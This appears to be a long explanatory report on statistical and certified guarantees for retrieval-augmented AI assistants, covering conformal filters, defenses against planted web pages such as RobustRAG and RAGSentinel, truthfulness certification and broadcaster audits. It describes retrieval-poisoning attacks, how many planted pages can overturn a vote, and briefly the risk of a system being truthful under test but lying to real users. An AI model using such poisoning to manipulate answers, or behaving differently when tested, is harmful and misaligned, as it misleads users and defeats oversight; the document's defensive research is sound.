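In agentic retrieval, each passage's score depends on its similarity to the query that first found it, and the agent writes the later queries. If the agent confuses two bridges with the same name and searches for the wrong one, pages about the wrong bridge will match that query well, so claims taken from them can also score highly. The guarantee still holds on average if calibration answers go wrong in this way just as often, but the score is then less useful for finding the errors. Both studies also selected questions whose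 evidence was available in a fixed Wikipedia collection, so they don't show how well the filter would work on questions that the collection can't answer.

### Evidence for and against a claim

A filter that returns only the claims that pass hides disagreement among the pages. The method in *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Jenkins and Cardei, 2026) instead gives the user two sets of passages for each claim, one supporting it and one contradicting it. If the retrieved passages include real support for the claim, the first set is guaranteed to contain at least one supporting passage with probability 1 − α. The same guarantee holds for the second set and contradicting passages. If the retrieved passages include both kinds, both sets contain a valid passage with probability at least 1 − 2α.

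A small model estimates the probability that a passage supports a claim. For each calibration claim, the developer records the highest estimate among the passages that support it. The developer sets a cut-off low enough to include the passage with that estimate for a share 1 − α of the claims, with the same correction for sample size as before. Every passage above the cut-off enters the supporting set. The developer sets a separate cut-off for contradiction in the same way.

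Jenkins and Cardei tested this mainly on VitaminC, which pairs claims with different versions of the same Wikipedia paragraph. One claim was that fewer than 40,626 coronavirus cases had been confirmed by 10 February 2020. One version gave 40,625 cases and another gave 40,627, and the method placed them in opposite sets. Across 2,000 test claims with a 90% target, the supporting set contained a valid passage 92.1% of the time and the contradicting set 92.9%. On claims with both kinds of evidence, both sets contained a valid passage 84.3% of the time, compared with the guaranteed 80%.

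The sets are not very precise. The supporting set had 3.3 passages on average, and typically fewer than half of them supported the claim.

Coverage fell short of its target on FEVER, another collection of claims about Wikipedia. With a 90% target, it was 83.3% for support and 81.5% for contradiction, and with an 80% target, coverage of contradictions was 67.3%. When the researchers shuffled the claims before splitting them, the shortfall shrank but remained. They suspect that claims about different Wikipedia pages differ in difficulty. Cut-offs also transferred badly from one collection to the other. With a cut-off from FEVER, support coverage on VitaminC was 77.9% instead of 90%.

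The system also compares the strongest passage in each set to decide whether the evidence supports the claim, contradicts it or doesn't settle it. The guarantee doesn't cover this verdict. When Jenkins and Cardei used a weaker model to score the passages, support coverage stayed close to the target, but accuracy on claims with a clear answer fell from about 90% to 52%.

In a small trial of a complete system, researchers turned 60 VitaminC claims into questions, searched 15,000 passages by keyword and had a language model answer from the results. The answers contained 194 claims, of which 170 were about missing context rather than the question. The search had found no supporting passage for 176 of the 194 claims, but the system labelled 54.5% of these as supported. The search had found no evidence on either side for 142 claims, yet the system never declined to give a verdict. For the few claims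 with evidence, coverage was good, at 17 of 18 for support and 35 of 36 for contradiction.

### The bridge answer after filtering

Suppose the retriever returns only the seven pages that give 1913, and the scorer checks each claim against them. "The bridge opened in 1913" gets the maximum score because every page supports it, so it passes any threshold that a claim can pass.

What the guarantee covers depends on how the labeller checked the calibration answers. A labeller who judged claims against the retrieved pages would have accepted errors like 1913 as true. In that case the guarantee covers only whether the pages support an answer, and 1913 satisfies it. If the labeller used independent records instead, such as newspapers from the time, they would have rejected such errors, and 1913 counts towards the error rate of up to 10% that the guarantee permits.

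Even with independent labels, the filter can't remove the false claim without also removing true claims that have the same score. If too many calibration answers contain a false claim with the maximum score, the filter deletes every claim, including dates that are correct on the pages. Otherwise, it lets false claims with that score through. It also can't change 1913 to 1931, because it only deletes claims.

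Passing on all ten pages gives the scorer more evidence, but the result depends on how it combines them. Two of the scorers that Chen and colleagues tested compare a claim with each sentence of the reference. One averages the results, ignoring irrelevant sentences. If support counts as 1 and contradiction as 0, it gives 1913 a score of 0.7 and 1931 a score of 0.3, so the system would remove the true answer, 1931, first. The other treats a claim as contradicted if any sentence contradicts it, which applies to both years. With a moderately strict threshold, the system would then give no date, although three of its pages have the right one.

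The method of Jenkins and Cardei suits this case better. For the claim that the bridge opened in 1913, it should put at least one of the seven pages in the supporting set and at least one of the other three in the contradicting set, so the user can see there is something to check. The system's verdict would still be almost arbitrary, because it would depend on which single page gives its year most clearly. If the search had missed the three pages that give 1931, the guarantee for the contradicting set would not apply, because it covers only claims that some retrieved page contradicts.

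## Guarantees that planted pages cannot change the answer

Statistical guarantees describe an average over questions like those in the calibration set, so they do not protect against someone who publishes a page to change the answer to one particular question. A single planted page can be enough. Fasolino (2026), in *In RAG We Trust?*, altered passages of evidence that a small Llama 3.1 model (8 billion parameters) then used to check claims. The model was fooled 35.7% of the time with one altered passage, 54.0% with two and 72.0% with three, compared with 0.4% when all the passages were intact.

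Another kind of certificate guarantees that a limited number of planted pages cannot change the answer, whatever those pages contain. In *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) present RobustRAG, which they believe is the first system with such a guarantee. They assume an attacker who knows the question and every detail of the system, can write anything on up to k′ of the k retrieved pages, and can choose where those pages rank, but can't change the model. In the milder version of the threat, the planted pages push the lowest-ranked pages off the list. In the harsher version, they can replace any of the original pages.

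### Answering from one page at a time

If all ten pages go into one prompt, a single page can influence how the model reads the other nine. RobustRAG prevents this by keeping the pages apart:

1. The system divides the pages into groups, usually of one page each.
2. The model answers the question from each group separately, or says "I don't know" if the group doesn't help.
3. The system extracts the keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each one. A keyword counts once per answer, however often the answer repeats it.
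4. It keeps the keywords whose count is at least μ = min(α·n, β), where n is the number of groups that gave an answer, and α and β are settings.
5. The model answers the question again from the surviving keywords alone, without seeing any page.

Xiang and colleagues count keywords instead of whole answers because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are the same answer in different words. For short questions they set α = 0.2 and β = 3, so if all ten pages give an answer, a keyword must appear in at least two of those answers to be kept.

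In the bridge example, 1913 gets seven votes and 1931 gets three, so both survive. The final prompt lists the keywords alphabetically without their counts, so the model can't tell that 1913 had more support and might choose either. With the stricter settings the researchers used for biographies (α = 0.4 and β = 4), a keyword needs four votes, and only 1913 survives.

RobustRAG also has a version that doesn't use keywords. The model writes a single answer one fragment of text at a time. For each fragment, it calculates probabilities from each page separately, and the system adds them up. One page can add at most 1 to any fragment's total, so a few planted pages can't change the choice when one fragment has a large lead over the others.

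### How a query is certified

Planted pages could contain infinitely many different texts, so nobody can test them all. The certificate works because all those texts can have only a few different effects on the keyword counts. For a given question, the procedure is as follows:

1. Remove the k′ lowest-ranked pages, which the planted pages might push out, and count the keywords in the answers from the rest.
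2. Sort the keywords by count. Those with at least μ votes always survive, because planted pages can't take votes away. Those with fewer than μ − k′ votes never survive, because planted pages can add at most k′. The attacker decides whether the keywords in between survive.
3. Have the model write a final answer for every possible combination of the in-between keywords.
4. Score each of these answers against a reference answer, and report the lowest score, τ.

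The procedure also repeats these steps for each possible number of planted pages that give an answer, from zero to k′, because this number affects the threshold μ. If there are more than 15 in-between keywords, there are too many combinations to try, so the researchers set τ to zero.

For questions with short answers, τ is either 1 or 0. If it is 1, the answer is right whatever the planted pages contain. Certified accuracy is the average of τ over a set of questions.

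The procedure needs a reference answer and untampered pages. Researchers have both for a test set, but a system answering a user's question has neither. The system can still work out whether a few pages could have changed its answer, but not whether the answer is right.

### The bridge under a majority vote

Suppose the opening year is chosen by majority vote, with one vote per page, and an attacker replaces some of the pages that give 1913 with pages that give 1931.

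| Pages replaced | Votes for 1913 | Votes for 1931 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 3 | 1913 |
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 1913 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | tie |
| 3 | 4 | 6 | 1931 |

Each replacement takes a vote from the winner and gives one to its rival, so the lead shrinks by two. The winner is safe from k′ replacements if

(votes for the winner) − (votes for the runner-up) > 2k′.

Here the lead is 4, so the answer survives any one replacement, but two can force a tie. If planted pages can only push out the lowest-ranked pages, this happens only if the two lowest-ranked pages both gave 1913.

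The vote therefore has a valid certificate against one planted page, but the certified answer is false. The certificate would have been the same if seven pages had given 1931 and three 1913, because the calculation uses only the sizes of the two groups. In RobustRAG's terms, the false answer would get τ = 0, but only because someone compared it with the right date.

This is in effect a consistency test that changes a few pages instead of the wording of the question. Like a rewording test, it can't rule out a wrong answer that stays the same.

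The guarantee protects the right answer if the pages that give it outnumber those that give any one wrong answer by more than 2k′. In practice, most of the retrieved pages must be right. They must also be independent, because the certificate counts pages, not the sources behind them. If seven websites copy one directory, a single edit to the directory can eventually change seven votes, although the certificate allowed for only one.

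The guarantee also blocks corrections. If the owner of one of the seven pages corrects the year to 1931, the vote is 6 to 4 and the system still answers 1913. The system can't distinguish an honest correction from a planted page, because each is a single page that disagrees with the majority.

### Certified accuracy and what it costs

Xiang and colleagues tested RobustRAG on 100 questions from each of several sets, using the top ten Google Search results for each question. The table shows the keyword method's results on RealtimeQA (questions about recent news) and Natural Questions, with one planted page allowed.

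| Model and questions | Ordinary system, no planted page | RobustRAG, no planted page | RobustRAG, certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, RealtimeQA | 69% | 71% | 38% |
| Llama 2 (7 billion), RealtimeQA | 61% | 64% | 34% |
| Llama 2 (7 billion), Natural Questions | 57% | 56% | 31% |
| GPT-3.5, RealtimeQA | 65.4% | 56.4% | 37.8% |
| GPT-3.5, Natural Questions | 58.8% | 54.2% | 37.0% |

The ordinary system has no certified accuracy, because one planted page could change any of its answers. RobustRAG could certify between just over half and about two thirds of the answers it got right. It did better on multiple-choice questions, where it can simply take a vote. GPT-3.5 answered 76.4% of these correctly without a planted page, and 69.6% were certified.

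An answer counted as correct if it contained the reference answer anywhere, so an answer to the bridge question that gave both years would pass.

The paper describes the loss of accuracy on short questions as minimal, apart from a drop of 7 points for Mistral with the version that adds up probabilities. Its appendix, however, shows a drop of 9 points for GPT-3.5 on RealtimeQA. Biographies got worse by more, because keywords leave out much of what a long text contains. A judging model scored them from 0 to 100, and GPT-3.5's average fell from 76.6 to 59.4.

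Certified accuracy is lower if the attacker can replace any page, as in the bridge table. For Mistral with the keyword method, it fell from 38% to 28% on RealtimeQA, from 26% to 20% on Natural Questions and from 71% to 59% on the multiple-choice questions. Certified accuracy falls further as more pages are planted. It stayed above 50% on the multiple-choice questions with three planted pages in ten, but reached zero on the open RealtimeQA questions with five.

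Certified accuracy is a lower bound, and accuracy under real attacks is usually higher. In tests with two known kinds of attack, one planted page made the ordinary Mistral and Llama 2 systems give the attacker's answer to 37–97% of short questions. With RobustRAG, this happened at most 15% of the time.

### Guarantees about embeddings and pages

Two methods from 2026 convert pages into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, and look for pages whose embeddings are close together. This avoids asking the model about each page separately.

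*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) starts from every possible combination of three retrieved pages, which gives 56 combinations for eight pages. It selects the combination at the centre of the smallest region that contains more than half of the combinations, averages the embeddings of the three pages in that combination, and passes the result to the model.

The guarantee requires more than half of the combinations to contain no planted page. With K pages, combinations of n and ε planted pages, this means

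C(K − ε, n) > ½ · C(K, n),

where C(K, n) is the number of ways to choose n pages from K. With eight pages and one planted, 35 of the 56 combinations are clean, which is enough. With two planted, only 20 are clean. The method therefore tolerates one planted page in eight, one in ten or two in twelve.

Its guarantee is weaker than RobustRAG's. It limits the angle by which the selected embedding can move, but doesn't ensure that the answer stays the same. In tests with one planted page in eight, the average limit ranged from 0.84 to 2.34 radians, or about 48 to 134 degrees. Two embeddings 90 degrees apart have zero similarity, so in some settings the limit allows almost any change of meaning.

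The method also needs clean and planted pages to have clearly different embeddings. The main text says the method doesn't assume a strict separation, but an appendix does assume a gap between clean combinations and those with a planted page. The appendix also says that no method of this kind can guarantee a clean selection without such a gap. Two pages about the bridge that differ only in the year would probably have nearly identical embeddings.

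PRA-RAG was tested against real attacks on three sets of questions, with one page in eight planted. With Mistral-7B, it gave the attacker's answer 1–3% of the time, compared with 9–24% for RobustRAG, but RobustRAG was 3–19 points more accurate during these attacks. With Vicuna-7B, PRA-RAG was better on both measures. When no page was planted, PRA-RAG was 1–14 points less accurate than the ordinary system.

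*RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) filters out suspicious pages before they reach the generator. A separate small model reads the question alone and then with each page, and the method measures the change each page makes to the model's internal state. It subtracts the average change, which mostly reflects the shared topic, then finds the centre of the remaining changes and removes pages that lie far from it. It passes at most half of the pages to the generator.

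Quan and colleagues prove that the selected pages include no planted ones under three assumptions:

- Fewer than half of the retrieved pages are planted, which means at most four in ten.
- The honest pages have similar effects on the small model.
- Every planted page has a clearly different effect from every honest page.

The required gap depends on the number of planted pages. One condition is that the spread of the honest pages, multiplied by k/(k − 2k′), must stay below a fixed limit, where k is the total number of pages and k′ is the number planted. With ten pages, this factor is 1.25 for one planted page and 5 for four. All else being equal, the honest pages can have only a quarter as much spread if the guarantee is to cover four planted pages instead of one.

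In tests with Mistral-7B and ten pages, attacks with one or two planted pages succeeded less than 14% of the time. With four or more, the attacker's answer became more common than the right one. The next table shows the results for Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters). In the attacks, one of the ten pages was planted.

| Questions | Accuracy, no planted page: ordinary / RobustRAG / RAGSentinel | Successful attacks: ordinary / RobustRAG / RAGSentinel |
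|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 78% / 67% / 71% | 38% / 6% / 3% |
| HotpotQA | 76% / 55% / 61% | 51% / 23% / 6% |
| MS-MARCO | 86% / 79% / 72% | 32% / 6% / 5% |

RAGSentinel stopped more attacks, but lowered accuracy by 7 to 15 points when there was no attack. With the other two models tested, accuracy fell by at most 6 points. RAGSentinel also assumes the attacker has no access to the small model, whereas RobustRAG's guarantee holds even if the attacker knows everything.

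The proof would still work if we replaced "honest" with "majority" and "planted" with "minority", because nothing in it depends on which pages are true. If the three pages that give 1931 had a clearly different effect on the small model, RAGSentinel would remove them and pass on five pages that all give 1913. The generator's input would then contain no conflict, and a user who asked whether any source gave a different year would be told that none did. Quan and colleagues acknowledge that a filtering mistake can leave users with a confidently wrong answer and no visible sign of the failure.

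### Whether web search meets the conditions

All these guarantees depend on a limit on the number of bad pages. Xiang and colleagues argue that the limit is small for web search, because the search engine is trustworthy and an attacker is unlikely to control all of the top-ranked websites. But an attacker can defeat a vote by controlling far fewer. To withstand two replaced pages out of ten, the vote must be at least 8 to 2. For three pages it must be at least 9 to 1, for four it must be unanimous, and no vote can withstand five.

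Researchers who study attacks often assume more planted pages than this allows. *GuardRAG* (2026) uses five per question and considers cases where at least three reach the top ten results. These experiments insert passages into a collection, so they don't show how often that many planted pages reach the top results on the web.

One party can also fill several of the top search results without any attack. If someone asks about a company's minor product, four of the top ten results might be the company's own website, two news sites that reprinted its press release and a review it paid for. On an obscure subject, few of the other pages may answer the question at all. A vote between only two pages can't guarantee that the answer will stay the same if even one of them is replaced.

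Developers can also use other information, such as the search ranking, to limit the influence of such pages. *ReliabilityRAG* (2025) also answers from each page separately, but then looks for large sets of pages whose answers don't contradict each other and considers the ranking when choosing among them. In the bridge example, the largest such set is still the seven pages that give 1913. Considering the ranking helps if the search engine ranks reliable pages higher. Xiang and colleagues chose not to rely on rankings or dates because attackers can manipulate both.

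Answering from one page at a time also makes many multi-hop questions unanswerable, such as when the designer of a bridge died. If the name is on one page and the date on another, a model that sees only one of them should reply "I don't know". In tests by Quan and colleagues, RobustRAG lowered accuracy by 16 to 21 points on HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from several documents, and by 6 to 11 points on Natural Questions, which fits this explanation.

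When a question needs information from two pages, larger groups would help only if both pages happened to be in the same group, and they would let each planted page corrupt a larger share of the answers. Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting such questions into steps and applying RobustRAG to each. Each step would then need enough agreeing pages of its own. If one step asked for a designer's name and only one page gave it, someone could replace that page and change the final answer.

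Finally, a vote treats honest pages in the minority as if they were planted. This matters most when facts have recently changed. If seven pages still name Alex Chriss as PayPal's chief executive and three name Enrique Lores, the vote gives the old answer and certifies it against one planted page. Xiang and colleagues accept that no method can answer reliably from the pages alone unless useful pages outnumber malicious ones, but here the vote gives the wrong answer even though none of the pages are malicious.

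## Certifying a system that searches the live web

The vote that names PayPal's former chief executive still has a valid certificate, because the guarantee is only about planted pages. People who buy, regulate or rely on a search assistant want a broader assurance that it states the truth after release. Evans and colleagues worked out what measurements and institutions that assurance would require. They propose a certification body to test systems before release and an adjudication body to judge challenged statements afterwards.

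### What the certifier measures

A certifier could measure how often a system states falsehoods on average, and how bad its falsehoods are in the worst case.

For the average, the certifier has to choose whether to count falsehoods per claim, per question or per conversation. Counting per claim lets a developer lower the rate by training the system to add obvious truths. If "The bridge opened in 1913" is false, adding four undisputed facts lowers the falsehood rate from 100% to 20%. An average of accuracy scores can also let many small inaccuracies outweigh one clear lie. Evans and colleagues suggest scoring each claim as (1 − accuracy)ᵃ, where raising a gives more weight to severe falsehoods. With a = 1, ten claims that are each 0.9 accurate count as much as one complete falsehood. With a = 3, they count a hundredth as much.

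To test the worst case, the certifier searches for inputs that produce serious falsehoods. Evans and colleagues doubt that any system could avoid all of them, since models behave erratically on some inputs. They would settle for weaker properties, such as never lying to defend an earlier mistake. When a system searches the web, its inputs include the pages it reads as well as the question. A certifier who varies only the questions will miss falsehoods that appear once someone publishes a misleading page, so the certifier would have to plant misleading pages too.

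Evans and colleagues would count a false statement as a violation only if AI systems of the time should have been able to recognise it as unacceptably likely to be false. They call such statements negligent falsehoods. One way to judge negligence is to put other systems in the same situation and see whether almost all of them do better. In the bridge example, the other systems would find the same ten pages, and most would probably answer 1913 too. Evans and colleagues also excuse a statement based on an outside source if there were good reasons to believe the source. A system that answers 1913 could therefore keep a certificate against negligent falsehoods. That seems fair to the developer, who could hardly have prevented the error, but the user still gets a wrong answer.

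The test questions also have to resemble what people really ask. Evans and colleagues think this is feasible for structured tasks such as customer service, but difficult for general conversation. Human testers are slow and expensive, and if the certifier replaces them with automated ones, a system might be truthful during the test but lie to real people.

Finally, the certifier has to show that the certified system is the one the public uses. Users can't inspect software that runs on a company's computers, and Evans and colleagues know of no general solution unless users can trust some of the remote hardware or software. A weaker option is to audit companies occasionally and severely punish any that deploy a system other than the certified one. Users could then check which company runs the assistant, whether it holds a certificate, and whether it has ever lost one. Even a perfect check would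 confirm only the developer's part of the system, because other people own the web pages it searches and can edit them at any time.

### How many clean answers a claim needs

Evans and colleagues point out that if a system states a falsehood on one input in 1,000, the certifier needs thousands of inputs to estimate the rate. We can work out how many. Suppose a system's true rate of false answers is p, and the certifier asks n independent questions. The probability that none of the answers is false is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

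(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

If 3,000 answers contain no falsehoods, the certifier can say with 95% confidence that at most one answer in 1,000 is false. If the test finds a few false answers, the same claim needs a larger sample.

| Claim about the rate of false answers | Questions needed if none is false | If one is false | If two are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 1 in 100 | about 300 | about 470 | about 630 |
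| At most 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | about 4,700 | about 6,300 |
| At most 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 47,000 | about 63,000 |

A good system can fail such a test by bad luck. If its rate of false answers is one in 10,000, it will give at least one false answer in a test of 3,000 questions 26% of the time. A worse system can pass if the developer keeps testing it. A system with a rate of one in 1,000 gets through 3,000 questions with no false answers 5% of the time, so a developer who runs 14 such tests has about an even chance of getting a clean one to publish. The certifier should therefore choose the questions and report every test.

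If the judges miss one falsehood in five, the bound on the falsehood rate rises from 3/n to 3/(0.8n), so 3,000 answers in which they find no falsehoods support a bound of one in 800 rather than one in 1,000.

The calculation also assumes that the questions are independent. Suppose the certifier asks ten questions about each of 300 bridges, such as when it opened, how old it was in 1950 and whether it was open in 1920. The system answers all ten from the same pages, so nearly all the answers will be right if those pages have the right year, and most will be wrong if they have the wrong one. Ten answers then provide little more evidence than one, so the test has roughly 300 independent observations instead of 3,000, and the bound is one in 100.

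The certifier can avoid this by drawing questions at random from all those that users have asked. The sample then gives a valid bound even if some questions share pages, but only for the web as it was during the test. Suppose 100 of the sampled questions depend on one directory of bridges, which is correct at the time. If its owner later imports a faulty file, many of those answers could become false at once. For predicting next month's accuracy, the 100 correct answers are therefore closer to one observation than to 100.

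### What can change after the test

A certificate for a search assistant might include a measured error rate, the threshold of a conformal filter, and a guarantee that a vote among pages withstands a certain number of planted pages. Changes after the test affect these parts differently.

| What changes | What it voids |
|---|---|
| The model | The error rate and the threshold, because both describe the old model's answers. Each vote needs a recount, because the new model may take a different answer from the same page. |
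| The prompt (the developer's written instructions) | The same parts as a new model. If the new prompt makes the system search less often, more answers will come from memory, where a guarantee about pages doesn't apply. |
| The search index | The error rate and the threshold, to the extent that users' questions depend on pages that have entered or left the index. Votes on those questions need a recount. |
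| The ranking | The same parts as the index, for questions whose top pages change. The assumed limit on planted pages also needs a new justification, because they may now find it easier to reach the top ten. |
| The pages | The votes on every question that uses an edited page, and, as edits accumulate, the error rate and the threshold. |
| The facts | The answer key for questions such as who runs PayPal, and with it the error rate and the threshold. |

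In practice a small change may do little harm to the threshold, but when Chen and colleagues calibrated a filter on another model's answers, it often missed its target.

Changing the model can also improve one measure and worsen another. Google moved its AI Overviews from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3 between late 2025 and early 2026, and the startup Oumi had usable results from both versions for 158 questions. According to Webb, the share of answers that were right rose from 89% to 94%, while the share that were right and fully supported by the cited pages fell from 52% to 38%. The gain is about eight answers and could be chance, but the loss is about 22, so a certificate of support from 2025 would probably have been out of date within months.

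Developers can notify the certifier when they change the model or the prompt. But another company may control the search index and the ranking, and page owners have no reason to notify anyone. A certificate should therefore expire after a fixed time as well as after any change by the developer. If page edits and new events made one answer in 2,000 false each week, a system with no false answers on the day of the test would have one in 1,000 after two weeks. The certifier might not have finished checking 3,000 answers by then.

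### Challenged statements and who decides what is true

Adjudication makes up for some of this because it judges what the system says to users after release. Someone reports a statement, and the adjudication body decides whether the statement, or the system as a whole, violated the standard. The body doesn't have to guess what users will ask, but it needs a record of each statement and its context. For a search assistant, the record should include the retrieved pages, since they may have changed by the time someone complains. Evans and colleagues suggest that cheap software could assess most suspect statements, leaving expert panels or juries to investigate the hardest ones.

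However, people can report only the falsehoods they notice. A reader who follows the link and finds 1913 on the page has no reason to complain. Evans and colleagues also suggest searching a system's first few hundred conversations after release for falsehoods, with the users' consent, even if nobody has complained. If 300 independent answers contained no falsehoods, the certifier could put the rate of false answers at no more than one in 100.

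Both bodies need a way to decide what is true, and Evans and colleagues worry about who would control that process, mentioning the Ministry of Truth in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. A government might appoint sympathetic judges, whose rulings could last for a long time as precedents. Either body might also use AI judges that it had approved as truthful, and these could repeat its early mistakes. A careless adjudicator could also do damage. One who looked up the bridge on the web would mostly find 1913, and might rule against a system that had correctly answered 1931.

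Evans and colleagues recommend several safeguards:

- Systems should be free to contradict the accepted view, as long as they make clear that they are doing so.
- Rulings should rest on outside evidence instead of precedent, and the body should revise them when new evidence appears.
- There should be several evaluation bodies, at least at first, or a decentralised one modelled on Wikipedia or prediction markets.

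Having several evaluation bodies makes it harder for one actor to control what counts as true, but also gives interest groups more bodies to try to capture. For questions that the evaluators can't settle, Evans and colleagues suggest penalising only overconfident statements. That would work for disputes about the effects of a minimum wage, but it wouldn't protect anyone if the evaluators consider a false answer settled.

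### Audits of assistants in public use

Evans and colleagues also imagine organisations that test released systems and publish the falsehoods they find, as consumer groups do with other products. Broadcasters and journalism researchers have started to do this.

One of the largest of these audits is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of four assistants. The questions came from what audiences had searched for, such as "How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake?" 271 journalists judged 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them. They judged each answer by the facts on the date it was given, so an assistant did not lose marks for later events.

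| Assistant | Answers with any significant issue | Answers with a significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| All four | 45% | 31% |

The 45% includes missing links, missing context and opinions presented as facts, so it is not a rate of false answers. The closest figure to a falsehood rate is the 20% of answers with significant inaccuracies, including misquotations. The assistants declined 17 of 3,113 questions, or 0.5%, compared with 3% in the BBC's first study a few months earlier.

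The 2,709 answers came from only 30 questions, so they are far from independent. The share with a significant issue other than sourcing ranged from 9% on how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup to 48% on whether Trump was starting a trade war. The report gives these rates for the six best and six worst questions. If the rates for the other 18 are spread evenly in between, the audit measures the average about as precisely as 550 answers to unrelated questions would.

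Some design choices also make the audit less representative. Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own content where possible, which most people wouldn't add. Many broadcasters normally block AI assistants from their websites but lifted the blocks for the test, so the assistants had sources that may be unavailable in ordinary use. Project teams rechecked every significant issue the journalists found, which would remove false alarms but not catch errors the journalists missed. The broadcasters also have an interest in the result, since they want more control over how AI companies use their work.

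Still, this audit covers the product with its default settings, and it includes news that no test before release could have included. Repeating an audit can also show changes over time. According to DW, one of the German broadcasters that took part, the BBC's first study found that almost a fifth of answers citing BBC content introduced factual errors. Between the two rounds, the share of the BBC's answers with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37%. Some of this improvement may be due to easier questions, because the organisers of the larger study had to choose them further in advance and so included fewer fast-moving stories. In Poland, a press readership research body repeated the international study and presented its findings in January 2026. *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości* (Markowska, 2026) reports that the results were similar.

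The audit was also partly out of date when the EBU and BBC published it in October 2025, because ChatGPT's default model had changed from GPT-4o to GPT-5. Free users of Copilot and Perplexity couldn't choose a model, and the report doesn't name one for either, so a certificate could not have stated which model version it covered. The audit collected about as many answers as are needed to support a claimed error rate of one in 1,000, and it took 271 journalists to judge them.

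Oumi's audit for the New York Times relied on AI judges instead. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that the audit covered 4,326 searches in two rounds, and that accuracy rose from 85% in October to 91% in February, after Google had changed the model. Webb's 1,609 assessed overviews are those in which every citation linked to an exact passage that Oumi could find, and the rest may have been better or worse. A person checked a sample of 25 accurate overviews and found no false positives from Oumi's model for judging support. The sample is small, so even a judge that was wrong on 11% of overviews would have a 5% chance of making no errors in it.

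Google's spokesperson said the study had "serious holes". The company prefers a set about a quarter the size, whose answers its own staff have rechecked, so people disagree about who should write the answer key even for short factual questions. Webb replies that Gemini models' scores on the two sets differ by no more than about three percentage points. Google's complaint that the questions are unlike real searches seems stronger. According to The Decoder, OpenAI kept only questions that at least one AI model had got wrong, so the error rate on ordinary searches may be lower than 9%. The audit also didn't compare the overviews with what people would have learned from ordinary search results. Both sides have a commercial interest, because Oumi sells tools for building models like its judge and Google sells the search engine.

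Unlike a test before release, Oumi's audit can show the combined effect of Google's search and Google's model on the page that people see. It can also show that a change of model moved accuracy and support in opposite directions.

Futurism's *If You Use AI Chatbots to Follow the News* describes a test by Jean-Hugues Roy, a journalism professor in Montreal. Every day for a month, he gave seven chatbots the same prompt, asking for the five most important news events in Quebec that day and a link to an article for each. If they had all complied every day, he would have received at least 1,050 links. He counted 839, of which 311 led to an actual article, and only 142 of those articles matched the chatbot's summary. The failures persisted across a month of new events, which a single-day test could not have shown. But the test doesn't measure how much answers vary, because the right answer changed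 every day.

Academic audits have looked at narrower problems. Seo and colleagues examined far more material but judged how well the models cited, not whether the answers were true. Walters and colleagues chose facts that had changed after the models' training ended, so a test run before the changes could not have included them.

None of the audits by the broadcasters, Oumi or Roy repeated a question with a settled answer to see how often the response changed. This is a serious gap, because identical Google searches seconds apart can produce different overviews. The EBU and BBC list "inappropriate sensitivity to prompt wording" among assistants' faults in a companion toolkit for developers. Their data might help measure it, since each assistant answered each question up to 23 times, in 14 languages. However, each version asked for a different broadcaster's content, so some differences between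 the responses would be legitimate. A better design would ask each assistant a few hundred questions with settled answers several times a day for a month. Differences within a day would mostly reflect chance, and drift over the month would reflect changes to the system or the web.

### Whether any scheme in force certifies truthfulness

None of these audits leads to a certificate, and none of the works discussed here describes an existing scheme that certifies the truthfulness of an assistant's answers. The closest is a proposal from the University of Bonn. *Catalog of General Ethical Requirements for AI Certification* (Corrêa and Mönig, 2024) includes truthfulness among six principles that developers should meet, along with others such as privacy and fairness. The requirements vary in strictness with the risk classes of the EU's AI Act. Corrêa and Mönig describe the catalogue as a potential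 blueprint and recommend that developers also monitor how their systems perform in real use.

The broadcasters' demands also suggest that no binding scheme covers news answers. The EBU (2025) pressed European and national regulators to enforce existing laws on information integrity, digital services and media pluralism. It also called for continuing independent monitoring and sought ways to repeat its research regularly. In July 2026, the EBU was still asking for enforceable accountability from AI companies for the accuracy of AI-generated news (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026). A national or industry scheme may exist somewhere, but the EBU would have had less reason to ask if an effective one already applied to the main assistants.

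### A certificate that could be defended

A certifier could still defend a narrow claim. The example below is invented.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Question type | Questions in English that ask for the year in which a British bridge opened, if a newspaper or official record from the time gives the date |
| Sample | 1,000 such questions, drawn at random from those that users asked in October 2026 |
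| System | Assistant X, version 4.2, with copies of its model, prompt and search settings on file with the certifier |
| Measure | Share of questions answered with a year that contradicts the record |
| Judges | Two archivists, who work separately and have no ties to the developer |
| Result | 928 right answers, 12 false answers and 60 refusals |
| Bound | With 95% confidence, fewer than 2% of such questions in October 2026 got a false year |
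| Expiry | 30 November 2026, or as soon as the developer changes the model, the prompt or the search settings |

The 2% bound allows for the chance that the system was lucky to give only 12 false answers in 1,000. A system with a true rate of 1.94% would give 12 or fewer only 5% of the time. The certificate has to report refusals, because a system could meet the bound by declining nearly every question. The certificate also doesn't cover bridges without a surviving record, which are probably the ones the web gets wrong most often.

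The statistics apply only to October, so extending the certificate to the end of November assumes that the web changes slowly. The certifier can check this assumption with 100 new questions a week. If the false answer rate rose to 10%, each check would find about ten false answers instead of one or two.

The false answer 1913 could be one of the 12. The certificate would still be valid, but anyone who asked about that bridge would get the wrong year. Users can learn from the certificate how often to expect such errors on questions of this type, but not which answers are wrong.

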